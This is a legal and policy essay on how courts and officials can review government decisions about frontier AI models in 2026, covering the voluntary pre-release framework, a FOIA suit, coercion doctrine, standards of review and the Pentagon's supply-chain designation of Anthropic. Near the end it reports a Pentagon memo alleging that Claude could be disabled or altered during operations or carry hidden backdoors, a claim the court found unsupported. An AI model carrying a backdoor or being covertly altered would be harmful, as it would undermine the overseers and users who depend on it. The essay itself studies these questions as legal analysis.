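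The argument for these limits is that nearly every government decision changes somebody's risk a little. If that were enough to bring a challenge, judges would be supervising all of public policy. They would also have to estimate the probability of disasters that have never happened, which even specialists find difficult. People hurt by a model can still sue the company for damages.

That last point is much weaker for the largest harms. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), filed in the San Francisco case, cites Anthropic's warning to investors, given that month, that a catastrophic AI incident could be too large for the whole insurance industry to cover. If no company or insurer could pay, a right to damages would do little for the victims and would give the company less reason to be careful. So it seems wrong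 to treat a risk as no injury merely because it is small for each person, though a legislature is better placed than a court to decide how large it must be.

### Decisions that courts do not review

Even someone with standing needs a decision that a court can review. Courts presume that they cannot review an agency's refusal to act, a rule that comes from *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985). In that case, prisoners facing execution by lethal injection asked the FDA to stop states from using drugs for a purpose it had not approved, and the FDA declined. The Supreme Court reasoned that an agency has to choose how to spend its limited staff and money, and that it is not using its power against anyone's liberty or property when it does nothing.

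The presumption does not hold if Congress has told the agency when it must act. If a law says the agency "shall" restrict any model that crosses a stated threshold, a court would have a standard to apply. A law that says the agency "may" restrict dangerous models would leave the public with little to enforce. The Court left open whether judges could also intervene if an agency adopted a policy so extreme that it amounted to abandoning its duties.

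The APA also generally limits review to final agency action, which means a completed decision with legal consequences. The usual test comes from *Bennett v. Spear* (1997), in which ranchers and irrigation districts challenged a wildlife agency's opinion that certain reservoirs needed more water to protect endangered fish. The opinion formally only advised the agency that ran the reservoirs, but the Court treated it as final because the wildlife agency had finished its work and the opinion changed what the other agency could lawfully do.

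Many steps in the government's review of a frontier model may fail this test. Officials who send a developer worrying evaluation results have not finished deciding. If they ask the developer to wait two weeks, they may have finished, but the developer has no legal duty to comply. Advice from the President's own staff may fall outside the APA altogether, since the President is not an agency.

A voluntary agreement is even harder to challenge, because the government can say that the company made the decision. In practice, though, the agreement may keep a model from customers as effectively as an order would.

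### Pre-release review in 2026

The federal system for reviewing models before release consists almost entirely of steps like these. President Donald Trump set it up with an executive order on 2 June 2026. *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026) gave officials 60 days to create a classified way of measuring models' hacking abilities. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models".

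Officials also had to design a voluntary framework under which developers could give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners", whom the government and the developer would choose together. The order states that it does not authorize compulsory licensing or approval of new models. Like many executive orders, it also creates no rights that anyone can enforce in court.

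The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) described the order as voluntary in form but backed by a substantial review process. The voluntary form matters most to a challenger, because classifying a model as "covered" imposes no legal duty on the developer, even though it might be a final decision. If officials kept a model for 60 days, the developer could not sue to enforce the 30-day limit, but it could release the model anyway if it accepted the risk of displeasing the government. If Congress later made testing compulsory for covered models, the same classification would probably become reviewable.

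OpenAI staged its release of GPT-5.6 later that month at the government's request, but the government issued no public order. A small security company that wanted the model but was not among the trusted partners could show an injury, since it would lack a tool that its competitors had. It could probably also show that the government caused the injury, because OpenAI had said it planned a general release until officials intervened. But the company would struggle to identify a final agency action, because the request had no legal force and OpenAI chose to comply.

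The administration completed the August framework by its 1 August deadline. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. The White House then decided not to publish the framework, and only participating companies would see the details, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026). People briefed on its contents said it covered only closed models, whose developers do not release the weights, and only those with "state-of-the-art" capabilities. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) found no clear definition of that phrase.

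Fortune (2026) reported that smaller developers therefore could not tell whether the framework would apply to them. Semafor reported that people in the industry also worried that companies left out of the briefings would not volunteer for review because they knew too little about it. This would make the framework less effective as a safety measure as well as unfair. In September, more than two dozen organizations from the left and right, led by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and the Center for Democracy and Technology, sent Trump a letter asking him to publish the framework.

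The September accord instead asked companies to improve their own controls. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed it with Trump on 29 September. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes commitments on internal controls, audits and board oversight. *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (Free Press Journal, 2026) reports that the accord is only "morally binding".

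The accord had no deadlines until December. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists those the companies have now accepted. By 31 December each must form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. Each company must have minimum internal standards for those controls in place by 31 January 2027, and aims to have an independent board committee meet by then to review its compliance.

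The auditors still have no deadline for finishing their work. If a company misses a deadline, members of the public will have no right to enforce it, though they might have a claim under state law if the company falsely advertised that it was complying.

### The suit over the August framework

A person whose Freedom of Information Act request fails can sue without showing any other injury. The Protect Democracy Project, a nonprofit, used this route because the public did not know enough about the framework to challenge it directly. Its *Complaint* (2026) argues that courts "cannot review action they cannot identify."

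The group asked four agencies for records on 7 August and sued them on 1 September. It wanted the framework's text, the legal authority behind it and the names of participating companies, along with similar information about a government clearinghouse for software flaws. It said it was not seeking classified material such as the capability thresholds.

Protect Democracy's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities* (2026) asked for a fast ruling because new models were already going through the review. State legislators, investors and independent evaluators also had decisions to make that month, and a victory a year later would do little to help them.

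The two sides reached an agreement in September, but the government still refused to hand over the main documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. In a letter of 30 October, it withheld all 30 records it had found, a total of 60 pages. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) summarizes the government's list:

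- The framework itself is seven pages long and dated 31 July.
- Another seven-page document is a draft executive order from May, which the government identified as the record about its legal authority.
- The other 28 records, 46 pages in all, are emails and one letter telling AI companies which trusted partners officials had cleared for early access to a model.

The government cited national security, confidential business information and the privacy of internal advice, among other grounds. The national security exemption covers properly classified information, but in August a White House official had reportedly defended keeping the framework private even though it was unclassified. There may be an explanation for this apparent inconsistency, such as a later decision to classify the framework or classified details in part of the text, and a judge could ask for one. No ruling on the exemptions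 had emerged by early November.

The list is informative even without the documents. If officials were clearing named companies for access, they were making individual decisions, whatever the framework calls them. A company that officials had refused could use such an email to argue that the government, not the developer, had shut it out, but it would still have to show that the email had legal consequences. Protect Democracy's suit cannot settle that question because it can win only the records.

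### When a request becomes unlawful pressure

Officials may ask a company to do something they could not order, but they may not use threats to suppress speech. *NRA v. Vullo* (2024) concerned Maria Vullo, who regulated insurance companies in New York. After a school shooting in 2018, she met executives of Lloyd's, an insurance market. According to the National Rifle Association (NRA), she offered to be lenient about unrelated violations if Lloyd's stopped doing business with gun groups.

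The Supreme Court unanimously held that, if this was true, Vullo had violated the First Amendment. She was free to criticize the NRA and urge companies to drop it, but she could not use her power over them to punish the NRA for its views. Coercion can include implied threats. Courts distinguish it from persuasion by looking at the official's tone, whether the official has power over the recipient, whether the recipient felt threatened, and whether the official mentioned adverse consequences.

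Several of these factors point towards coercion in GPT-5.6's case. About two weeks before OpenAI's limited release, the Commerce Department restricted Anthropic's models after the company declined to withdraw them voluntarily. According to Protect Democracy, Anthropic had ninety minutes to comply. OpenAI therefore knew, without being told, what might follow a refusal. In a leaked memo described by Lau and colleagues, Altman wrote that the limited release was not OpenAI's "preferred" method.

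However, there is no public evidence that officials threatened OpenAI, and a company can cooperate reluctantly because it thinks doing so is wise.

The larger difficulty is that *Vullo* protects speech. A developer would first have to convince a court that releasing a model is a form of speech, which is unsettled, and then show that officials were trying to suppress what it expressed. The ruling would therefore be most useful if officials objected to the content of a model's answers, such as those about politics, rather than to the risk of hacking.

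The NRA was able to sue Vullo even though she had put pressure on the insurers rather than on the NRA itself. A customer whose own speech suffered might likewise be able to sue when the developer preferred to stay quiet, but the customer would have to prove that government pressure caused the harm. In *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024), social media users lacked standing because they could not show that government pressure, rather than the platforms' own policies, had led platforms to restrict their posts. Even a strong claim may not lead to compensation. An appeals court held in 2025 that Vullo was immune from damages because the law had not been clear enough when she acted.

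### Is voluntary review good enough?

Voluntary review has advantages. Officials designed the August framework in two months, while the main federal bill on frontier models was still a discussion draft in June. They can also change the tests as models improve without waiting for Congress. Developers may be more open about a model's weaknesses if they do not expect their emails to be used as evidence in court. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that early access could help agencies find vulnerabilities before a model's public release.

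According to the same analysis, there could be gaps if major developers refuse to take part, the criteria are too narrow or 30 days is too short. A purely voluntary system cannot stop the least careful developer, who has the most reason to stay out. If officials respond by hinting at export controls, the system is no longer really voluntary, and companies do not get the protections of a formal order. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute told Semafor that the administration was creating a "de facto licensing regime".

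Speed and openness between companies and officials are good reasons to keep test results confidential for a while, but not to hide the rules of the procedure. The government could publish who qualifies as a trusted partner, how long a review lasts and which official decides, without giving attackers useful information. It could also put any request to delay a release in writing, with a short reason and an end date, and tell excluded applicants that officials had turned them down.

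A simple rule could leave testing voluntary and informal. To keep a model from people the developer was willing to serve, however, officials would need a legal power and would have to issue a decision that those people could challenge. This would slow some urgent requests, and officials might respond by making them over the phone. Even so, a developer could insist on a written request, which is hard to do now.

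### Finding someone to challenge a release

Better notice would help excluded customers more than it would help people at risk from a release. Congress or a state legislature could strengthen the public's position in several ways.

US environmental laws have allowed citizen suits since 1970. The Clean Air Act lets any person sue a polluter who breaks certain rules, or an agency that fails to carry out a definite duty. But the Supreme Court held in *Lujan v. Defenders of Wildlife* (1992) that Congress cannot abolish the constitutional requirement that the person suing has an injury. A law allowing anyone to challenge a dangerous release would run into the same problem, because the risk to each person is small and shared with many others.

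Citizen suits would work better for duties to publish information. In *FEC v. Akins* (1998), the Supreme Court let voters sue over records that they said a political group was legally required to disclose. The Court held that being denied the information was a sufficient injury, even though every other voter was denied it too. If Congress required an agency to publish its reasons for approving a model, a person who needed them could probably sue to enforce that duty. The reasons disclosed through the suit might then give others evidence for a stronger case.

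Another option is a right to petition the agency, with a deadline for its answer. Under the Toxic Substances Control Act, anyone can ask the Environmental Protection Agency to regulate a chemical, and the agency has 90 days to respond. If it refuses, petitioners who have standing can go to court, where a judge considers the evidence afresh. In 2016, campaigners petitioned for a ban on adding fluoride to drinking water. The agency refused, and in 2024 a federal judge found that fluoridation posed an unreasonable risk and ordered the agency to respond with regulatory action.

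That case took nearly eight years, far longer than a frontier model stays in use. Petitions could still be useful for AI if the agency had to answer them within, say, ten working days. A researcher who had found a serious flaw would get a reasoned reply, and the agency could not later claim that nobody had warned it. The agency would need to screen petitions carefully, because companies could use them to delay competitors and worried members of the public could send thousands about the same model.

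A public advocate could deal with some of this by combining similar complaints into one well-prepared case. Most US states have an office that represents household customers when energy companies ask to raise prices. Each customer has too little at stake to hire a lawyer, much like people who face a small risk from a model. A similar office for AI could employ technical experts and argue against an approval before the agency granted it. It should probably also be able to argue for users when a restriction went too far, or it might become a permanent lobby against release.

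The advocate's independence would be hard to secure. In June 2026 the Supreme Court ruled in *Trump v. Slaughter* that Congress could not protect members of the Federal Trade Commission from dismissal by the President. The President might therefore dismiss an advocate inside the executive branch for opposing a release the White House wanted. Congress could instead place the office under its own control, but the office could then probably argue before the agency but not sue it.

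The most workable arrangement probably combines an advocate who can intervene before a release, a public right to petition, and enforceable duties to publish reasons. None of these would apply to a release that a company decided on alone unless the law first required an agency to make a decision about the model.

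## Who reviews a decision, and how closely

Once a challenger has met the rules on standing and final agency action, a senior official or a federal judge may review the decision. The official can rewrite an order quickly but works for the agency that issued it. A judge is independent of the agency, but will usually only send a bad decision back to it.

### Four possible reviewers

A senior official in the same agency normally has the widest powers of review. When an agency hears an appeal from its own formal hearing, the APA gives it all the powers it had when making the first decision, unless the agency limits the issues. The official can therefore disagree with the result and change the terms, for example by replacing a ban on a model with a duty to block cybersecurity requests. The official may already have clearance to see classified test results.

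Internal review is weak on independence. In the Fable 5 dispute, for example, an under secretary would have been reviewing his superior's letter. But internal reviewers can spread the lessons of a case. *Remand and Dialogue* (Walker, 2021) draws on interviews with officials from appeal bodies at twelve federal agencies. Most of these bodies paid close attention when a court sent a case back, and the agencies used such rulings to train their staff.

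An independent expert board is outside the agency whose decisions it reviews. The Occupational Safety and Health Review Commission, for instance, is separate from the Labor Department and can uphold, change or cancel the citations that the department's inspectors issue to employers for unsafe workplaces. A similar board for frontier models could employ security engineers and repeat a disputed test.

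Such a board would be hard to set up and keep running. In 2021 the Supreme Court held that patent judges could not have the final say within the executive branch, because the President had not appointed them with the Senate's consent. Members of an AI board would need that kind of appointment, or a superior who could overrule them. After *Trump v. Slaughter*, the President could probably dismiss them. Vacancies could also halt the board's work, as they did at the safety commission, which lost its quorum in April 2023 and could not decide cases for more than two years.

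Specialised courts differ in how closely they review decisions. The Court of Appeals for Veterans Claims works from the agency's record and overturns findings of fact only if they are clearly wrong, while the US Tax Court usually hears evidence and decides for itself what a taxpayer owes. Judges who see the same kind of case every week learn the subject. Verkuil and Lubbers, who studied disability benefits, concluded that a specialised court would on balance improve that system. But frontier models might produce only a handful of cases a year, so assigning those cases to a few judges on an existing court would make more sense.

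A general federal court checks the agency's reasoning rather than deciding the matter again. It can suspend a restriction order, cancel it, or return it to the agency while leaving it in force, but it does not normally write new conditions. Walker lists thirteen ways judges can influence what happens next, such as setting a deadline, keeping the case before the same judges, or suggesting how the agency might solve the problem.

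| Reviewer | What it may examine | Whether it can substitute its own judgment | What it can order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Senior official | The whole file, often with new evidence | Yes | Uphold, cancel, send back or change conditions |
| Expert board | Whatever its statute allows, possibly new tests | Yes, if its statute says so | Usually the same |
| Specialised court | Usually the record; sometimes new evidence | On law; on facts, it varies by court | Uphold, annul or send back; sometimes decide the case itself |
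| General court | The record | On the meaning of statutes, but not on technical or policy choices | Uphold, annul, send back or suspend |

### How hard a court looks

Judges call their usual scrutiny of an agency's reasoning "hard look" review. In a 1970 opinion, Judge Harold Leventhal used the phrase for the look that the agency had to take at the problem. It now also describes the court's check of the agency's reasons against the evidence, a check that the car safety agency failed in *State Farm*.

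Eighteen days before *State Farm*, the Supreme Court decided a case that points the other way, *Baltimore Gas & Electric Co. v. NRDC* (1983). Environmental groups and others had objected to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's assumption, when licensing reactors, that permanently stored nuclear waste would release no radiation into the environment. Nobody could be sure of this, since no permanent store existed.

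The Court upheld the assumption unanimously. The Commission had openly discussed the uncertainty, used the assumption for a limited purpose, and offset it with deliberately pessimistic estimates elsewhere. It was also making predictions within its expertise, "at the frontiers of science", and the Court said judges should generally be most deferential when reviewing such predictions.

The two cases are compatible because the car safety agency had ignored an obvious option, while the Commission had acknowledged the weakness in its evidence and explained why it was going ahead. An agency that forecasts how much a model will help attackers next year can expect the same deference as the Commission. It should get less for a statement that its testers made 200 attempts, because that is a simple fact the judge can check.

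Lower courts have made a similar distinction. According to the Environmental Law Institute's *EPA On Appeal*, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) typically won disputes over whether its data were good enough or whether another technical model would have been better. The agency was vulnerable when its model did not suit the problem, when it contradicted itself, or when it left a step in its reasoning unexplained.

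Courts used to defer to agencies on questions of law as well. Under *Chevron* (1984), they had to accept an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute. According to Caputo, Justice John Paul Stevens, who wrote the opinion, said "When I get so confused, I go with the agency" while the justices were discussing the case.

*Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024) began when herring fishing companies objected to paying for the observers that a federal agency wanted on their boats. The Supreme Court overruled *Chevron* and held that the Administrative Procedure Act requires judges to decide for themselves what a statute means, though they may still learn from the agency's view.

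Suppose a statute covers any "new frontier model" and a developer releases an updated version of an approved one. Under *Loper Bright*, a court would decide for itself whether the update counts as new. If the statute instead covered models "that the agency determines to be capable of serious cyberattacks", Congress would have given the agency some discretion, and the court would check that the agency had stayed within its limits and reasoned properly. *Loper Bright* therefore makes the wording of an AI statute more important, but it does not allow judges to redo the agency's tests.

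### Tests that change during the review

AI evaluations go out of date quickly, so an agency may want to change its tests while an application is pending. The closest precedent is the Supreme Court's *FDA v. Wages and White Lion Investments, LLC* (2025). By 2021 the FDA had refused more than a million applications to sell flavoured e-cigarette products. Makers of dessert, candy and fruit flavours complained that the agency had told them to submit one kind of evidence and then rejected their applications for lacking another.

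The FDA had faulted the companies for not providing a randomized trial, a long-term study or similarly robust evidence that their flavours had benefits over tobacco-flavoured products. A federal appeals court ruled for the companies, but the Supreme Court unanimously set that ruling aside. Under the test it used, a court asks whether the agency changed its position and, if so, whether it acknowledged the change and gave good reasons for it, taking account of people who had seriously relied on the old position.

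The Court found no real change in the FDA's position on the main points. In its guidance, the FDA had asked for rigorous science without promising that any particular type of study would be enough, and had recommended comparisons with other products. An internal memo had called the lack of a trial or long-term study a "fatal flaw", but the agency had replaced the memo and said it had not relied on it.

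The FDA did make one mistake that it could not justify. It had told companies that their plans to keep the products from young people would be "critical", then did not review those plans "for the sake of efficiency". It argued that this was harmless because it had reviewed very similar plans from other companies and still turned those companies down. The appeals court had said that such an error is harmless only if the law required the agency to reach the same result. The Supreme Court thought this test too strict, but it sent the question back to the appeals court without deciding what the right test was.

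Suppose Congress requires approval before a frontier model's release. (Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, examine such a system, partly modelled on the FDA's, and worry that ordinary administrative procedure would be too slow for it.) In its March guidance, the agency asks for "rigorous evidence" about cyberattacks, gives the example of a test that allows one hour per task, and calls the developer's plan for detecting misuse "critical". In May the developer applies with a one-hour test and a plan. In June researchers show that models do far better with eight hours per task. In July the agency refuses approval because the developer did not submit an eight-hour test, and it does not read the plan.

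The developer would probably lose a challenge to the length of the test. One hour was only an example, so a court could find that the agency had applied the same general standard to new knowledge. If the guidance had said that a one-hour test "will be sufficient", the agency would have changed its position. It would then have to acknowledge the change, point to the June research, and consider what the developer had spent on the old test. The developer would gain little by arguing that it had expected the agency to be lenient. Gibson Dunn's *Supreme Court Upholds FDA's Denial Of Marketing Authorization For Flavored E-Cigarettes* (2025) quotes the Court as saying that a belief about how an agency will use its enforcement discretion is not a serious reliance interest.

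The developer's better argument is that the agency did not read its plan. The FDA could compare the plans it had skipped with many others, but an agency that sees a few frontier models a year would struggle to show that it had already rejected a nearly identical plan. The law is unsettled, however. The Regulatory Review notes that an agency may need to do more than show it would have reached the same result, and that the Court assumed without deciding that its rule on changes of position covers non-binding guidance.

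I think the Court was right to leave agencies room to change their tests, since otherwise they would have to approve models on evidence everyone knows is out of date.

But the ruling also gives agencies a reason to write vague guidance, because they can hardly contradict guidance that is vague. *Court tosses out lower-court ruling against FDA in flavored vape dispute* (Howe, 2025) describes a brief concurrence in which Justice Sonia Sotomayor saw the vagueness more favorably, as giving manufacturers flexibility about the form of their evidence. A fairer rule for AI would let the agency change the test but give the applicant a short time to take the new one before the agency refuses the model, since an eight-hour test takes much less time than a lawsuit.

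### What challengers finally get

A challenger who wins in court may not get the decision changed. *To the Chevron Station* (Schuck and Elliott, 1990) pointed out that most administrative lawyers assume a court's ruling controls what the agency does next. The figure usually quoted from the study is that challengers eventually won major changes in about 40% of the cases that courts sent back to the agency.

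More recently, Walker and a co-author used freedom of information requests to trace 213 cases that appeals courts had returned to the immigration authorities. The immigrant won at least some of the relief sought in 108 of them (50.7%) and lost outright in 44 (20.7%). Most of the others ended without a clear winner or were still pending. These results suggest that some judges exaggerated the risk that officials would just find another reason to refuse, a fear that had led them to avoid sending cases back.

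The delays were serious, though. The median time from the court's ruling to the last decision on file was 579 days, and the longest was more than nine years. If a developer had to wait 579 days for a new decision, demand for its model might be gone by the time it won permission to sell it.

Results for veterans are less encouraging. *Misunderstanding Chenery and the Problem of Reasons-or-Bases Review* (Ridgway and Ames, 2018) describes a study of 225 disputed issues that the veterans' court sent back to the agency in early 2011. Veterans won benefits on 92 of them (41%), but 60 of those wins depended on new evidence. Only 32, or 14% of all the issues, were won on evidence the agency already had when it first denied the claim. In most of the wins, then, the court's ruling helped by giving the veteran a chance to add evidence rather than by exposing a wrong decision.

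About four-fifths of that court's remands were for inadequate explanation. Ridgway and Ames argue that the judges should instead decide more often whether the agency was clearly wrong on the facts. Even in a specialised court, the judges disagreed about how much explanation was enough. In 2016 one judge sent back or annulled 60% of the issues they handled, and another only 26%.

None of these studies can show what would have happened without the court. The people studied had already persuaded a judge that something was wrong, and over 90% of the immigrants had lawyers. Benefits and asylum claims are very different from decisions about frontier models, where the agency may care much more about the outcome.

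A closer comparison may be the 2015 case in which the Supreme Court held that the EPA should have considered costs before deciding to regulate hazardous emissions from power plants. *Agency Behavior and Discretion on Remand* (Glicksman and Hammond, 2017) describes what followed. The appeals court left the rule in force while the agency reconsidered, and most of the electricity companies that had challenged the rule supported this because they had already invested in pollution controls. Early in 2016 the EPA again decided to regulate, relying on cost data it already had. If a court likewise left a restriction order in force, the developer would win its case but its model would stay off the market while the agency reconsidered.

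Changing how strictly courts review agencies may make less difference than lawyers expect. *Deference Realities* (Stiglitz, 2026) used language models to analyse about 500,000 published federal cases going back to 1875 and found no consistent link between the prevailing rule on deference and how often agencies won.

Agencies can respond to deference by taking more risks, as Stiglitz shows with a simple model. Suppose an agency chooses how bold a reading of a statute to adopt, on a scale from 0 to 1, and judges' tolerance for boldness is spread evenly over the same scale. The agency gains in proportion to its boldness if it wins and gets nothing if it loses. Its best choice is 0.5, and it wins half its cases. If judges then allow it an extra 0.2, it would win 70% of cases by staying at 0.5. But its best choice is now 0.6, where it wins only 60%, so the win rate shows only part of the effect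 of deference.

The model still predicts some increase, so the lack of one is informative. Stiglitz suggests that judges lack the time to redo most agency decisions, whatever the rule, and that they can get around the rule in the few cases they care about. If that is right, giving a court more clerks or technical staff might affect AI cases more than rewording the standard of review.

### Can judges assess a model evaluation?

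A judge with no technical training could easily miss a mistake in how testers ran a model evaluation, or treat a harmless irregularity as serious. Judge David Bazelon made the general argument in a 1976 case about lead in petrol, warning that review of scientific evidence by "technically illiterate judges" was "dangerously unreliable". He thought courts should make sure that agencies followed a good procedure and should not judge the science themselves.

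Leventhal, who sat on the same court, replied that judges had to learn enough of the technical background to do their job. They could notice that an agency had misdescribed a study without being able to design one. This seems right for many disputes about models. A judge can understand that the testers compared a model with last year's competitors instead of this year's, but may not be able to tell whether a particular set of hacking tasks resembles real attacks.

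Courts can also appoint their own experts. In 1996 a federal judge handling thousands of lawsuits over silicone breast implants appointed four scientists to examine whether the implants caused disease. The panel took about two years to report and found no good evidence that they did. An expert on model evaluations could work faster if given a narrower question. But in an ordinary APA case, the expert could explain the agency's record and usually could not add new tests to it. The court might also struggle to find a qualified expert who had not worked for the developer or one of its rivals.

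Another approach is for technical auditors to check the evaluation and for a court to check the audit. Caputo proposes "deference to audit" for the AI systems that agencies use in their own work. A court would defer to an agency that had tested its system against set standards of quality, fairness and accuracy. The idea could be extended to decisions about frontier models. Before restricting a model, the agency would have an outside team inspect the test logs, repeat a random sample of the tasks, and report any difference in the results. A judge would then ask whether the auditors were independent, had full access and followed a published method, which are familiar questions for a court.

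The audit would be only as good as its method, and if the largest developers wrote the method, it might suit their models. There are also few qualified auditors, and some of them depend on the same companies for access. Caputo suggests that AI could eventually help courts examine an agency's technical reasoning directly. This would make large records much easier to search, but a judge would need to think carefully before asking a model such as Claude to explain the evidence in a case about that model.

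The law limits Bazelon's own answer, which was to review only the procedure. In *Vermont Yankee* (1978), an earlier stage of the nuclear waste dispute, the Supreme Court ruled that judges generally cannot make agencies follow more procedures than the law requires. If decisions about models need independent audits or repeated tests, Congress or the agency will have to require them.

### A well-documented mistake

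An invented example shows what a review of the procedure can and cannot catch. An agency will approve a model if it completes fewer than 15% of a set of cyberattack tasks. The model completes 12 of the 200 tasks, or 6%. The agency publishes its method, answers every comment it receives and approves the model in a careful 40-page decision.

The software that let the model run commands had crashed in 140 of the tasks. The model completed 12 of the other 60, or 20%, so it should have failed.

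The logs showing the crashes are in the record. If an outside researcher had reported the crashes to the agency and it had ignored the comment, a court would very likely send the decision back. If nobody had noticed them, the judge would see a clear explanation that appeared to match the evidence and would uphold the approval. Process review therefore depends heavily on a capable opponent. A developer would search the logs of a test its model had failed, but it has no reason to question a test its model passed. Few other people have standing to challenge an approval.

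An auditor who reran just 20 randomly chosen tasks would almost certainly find the fault, because about 14 of them would have crashed the first time. A board with its own engineers could do the same.

Now suppose the software worked perfectly and the model did complete only 6% of the tasks, but each task lasted one hour, while real attackers would let the model work for a week. Suppose the agency had considered this and explained that longer tests were expensive and gave erratic results. An audit would confirm that the agency had run the test correctly. Under *Baltimore Gas*, a court would probably accept the one-hour limit as a matter of expert judgment, even if it was the wrong choice.

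Only a reviewer with the power to make the decision again from scratch could overturn the approval, by running longer tests or giving more weight to the danger. But that reviewer would be making the same difficult prediction as the agency and could also be wrong. Its decision would deserve more trust than the agency's only if it had better evidence, more expertise or less of a stake in the result.

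## National security claims and secret evidence

A reviewer needs to see the evidence to check a decision, however wide their powers. In national security cases, officials may ask a court to trust their judgment, and they may also refuse to show the challenger what they relied on. In 2026, after excluding Anthropic from its supply chain, the Pentagon mainly argued that courts should trust its judgment. Two federal courts reviewed the exclusion and reached opposite conclusions, although the government had put its whole record in one of the cases on the public docket.

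The exclusion restricted what the Pentagon and its contractors could buy and use. Unlike the June export order, it did not stop Anthropic from offering its models to the public. But a government defending a restriction order would probably make many of the same arguments.

### A dispute over contract terms

US defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. Anthropic's terms for military users allowed offensive cyber operations and analysis of foreign intelligence, but prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes a good working relationship between the two sides under those terms. The Pentagon gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it awarded the company an agreement worth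 up to $200 million.

That autumn the Pentagon asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses" of Claude. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, agreed to remove most restrictions but not those two. He argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons, and that the lawmakers who wrote existing surveillance law had not anticipated what AI could do. He also offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

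On 24 February 2026 Pete Hegseth, who heads the department, gave Anthropic three days to accept. If it refused, he said, he would designate it a supply chain risk, or he might use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions. He was threatening to treat Anthropic either as a danger to national security or as essential.

Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next afternoon, President Trump used social media to order every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. About an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation and added that no company doing business with the military could have "any commercial activity" with Anthropic. The government's lawyers later conceded that no statute authorized this wider ban.

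### Two statutes and a four-page memo

Hegseth signed the formal designations on 3 March. He used two laws, which define the risk differently and send challengers to different courts.

The older law, 10 U.S.C. 3252, dates from 2010 and lets him exclude a supplier from the Pentagon's national security systems because of the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or otherwise subvert them. Anthropic could challenge that designation in a federal trial court. The other law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, defines the risk more broadly. A company excluded under it has 60 days to petition an appeals court, the D.C. Circuit (Hickey 2026, *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Determination*). Anthropic filed in both courts on 9 March.

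Anthropic did so without having seen the main reasons. The notice it received on 4 March took effect immediately but contained little beyond the conclusions that the law requires. In its brief to the D.C. Circuit, the company said it did not receive the determination itself until 19 March (Anthropic, 2026).

The reasons came from a four-page memo by Emil Michael, the under secretary who had been negotiating with Amodei. Michael wrote that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation, and that the model might contain hidden biases or backdoors. He complained that Anthropic had acted in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". He also mentioned that an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in an operation, though Amodei had already told the Pentagon that the company did not object to that use.

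### The California ruling

Judge Rita Lin suspended the government's measures on 26 March and ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims on 27 August. By then the government had given up its main argument. It did not dispute Anthropic's evidence that the company cannot access, change or shut down a model running on military systems. The Pentagon also tests each new version before using it.

The government argued that Anthropic might secretly tamper with a future version of Claude. It conceded that Claude was technically no riskier than any other "black box" model. Anthropic differed from other developers only in that officials did not trust it.

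Lin held that distrust was not enough because, in her reading, the 2010 law is about covert sabotage, and a supplier that openly insists on contract terms is not an adversary. Hegseth had also skipped legally required steps. He had to tell Congress which less intrusive measures he had considered, but he only asserted that none were available. Pentagon regulations required a risk assessment from the under secretary for intelligence, but the assessment came from Michael, who held a different post.

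She also found signs that the reasons were contrived, as in the census case. Michael wrote his memo one business day after Hegseth announced the result. The day after the formal designation, Michael emailed Amodei that they were "very close" to a deal.

Lin ruled that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for criticizing it in public. Lin also ruled that the government had violated due process by giving the company no chance to respond beforehand, when Anthropic could easily have corrected the mistake about backdoors. The government pointed out that the 2010 law sometimes lets officials limit disclosure. Lin saw no sign that sensitive information had prevented officials from giving notice, since they had filed the entire record publicly.

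The judge set the designation aside and granted a permanent injunction, but left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier. Anthropic lost its separate claim that the President had exceeded his constitutional powers.

Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute (AFPI) agreed with Lin that invoking "national security" cannot end judicial review. But he argued that a company cannot embed itself in military systems and keep "a private veto over lawful operations". This is a strong argument for ending the contract, which Lin had allowed, but a weaker one for labelling the company an adversary.

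### The D.C. Circuit's ruling

The appeals court had been more sympathetic to the Pentagon from the start. In April, it refused to suspend the designation under the 2018 law. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interfering in how the military obtains AI during a war. However, they agreed to hear the case quickly.

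On 25 September the court ruled against Anthropic by two votes to one. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) sets out the reasoning of Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao. The 2018 law covers the risk that "any person" may "manipulate" a product to deny its function, and Katsas held that the person need not have a bad motive. The court did not doubt Anthropic's good intentions but treated them as irrelevant because the test "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it."

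The company objected that it had no remote kill switch. Katsas replied that the company shapes Claude's behaviour whenever it trains a new version, and that the Pentagon cannot keep using old versions forever. Hegseth was also entitled to make "a clean break" and did not have to examine every contractor's use of Claude to find a narrower solution.

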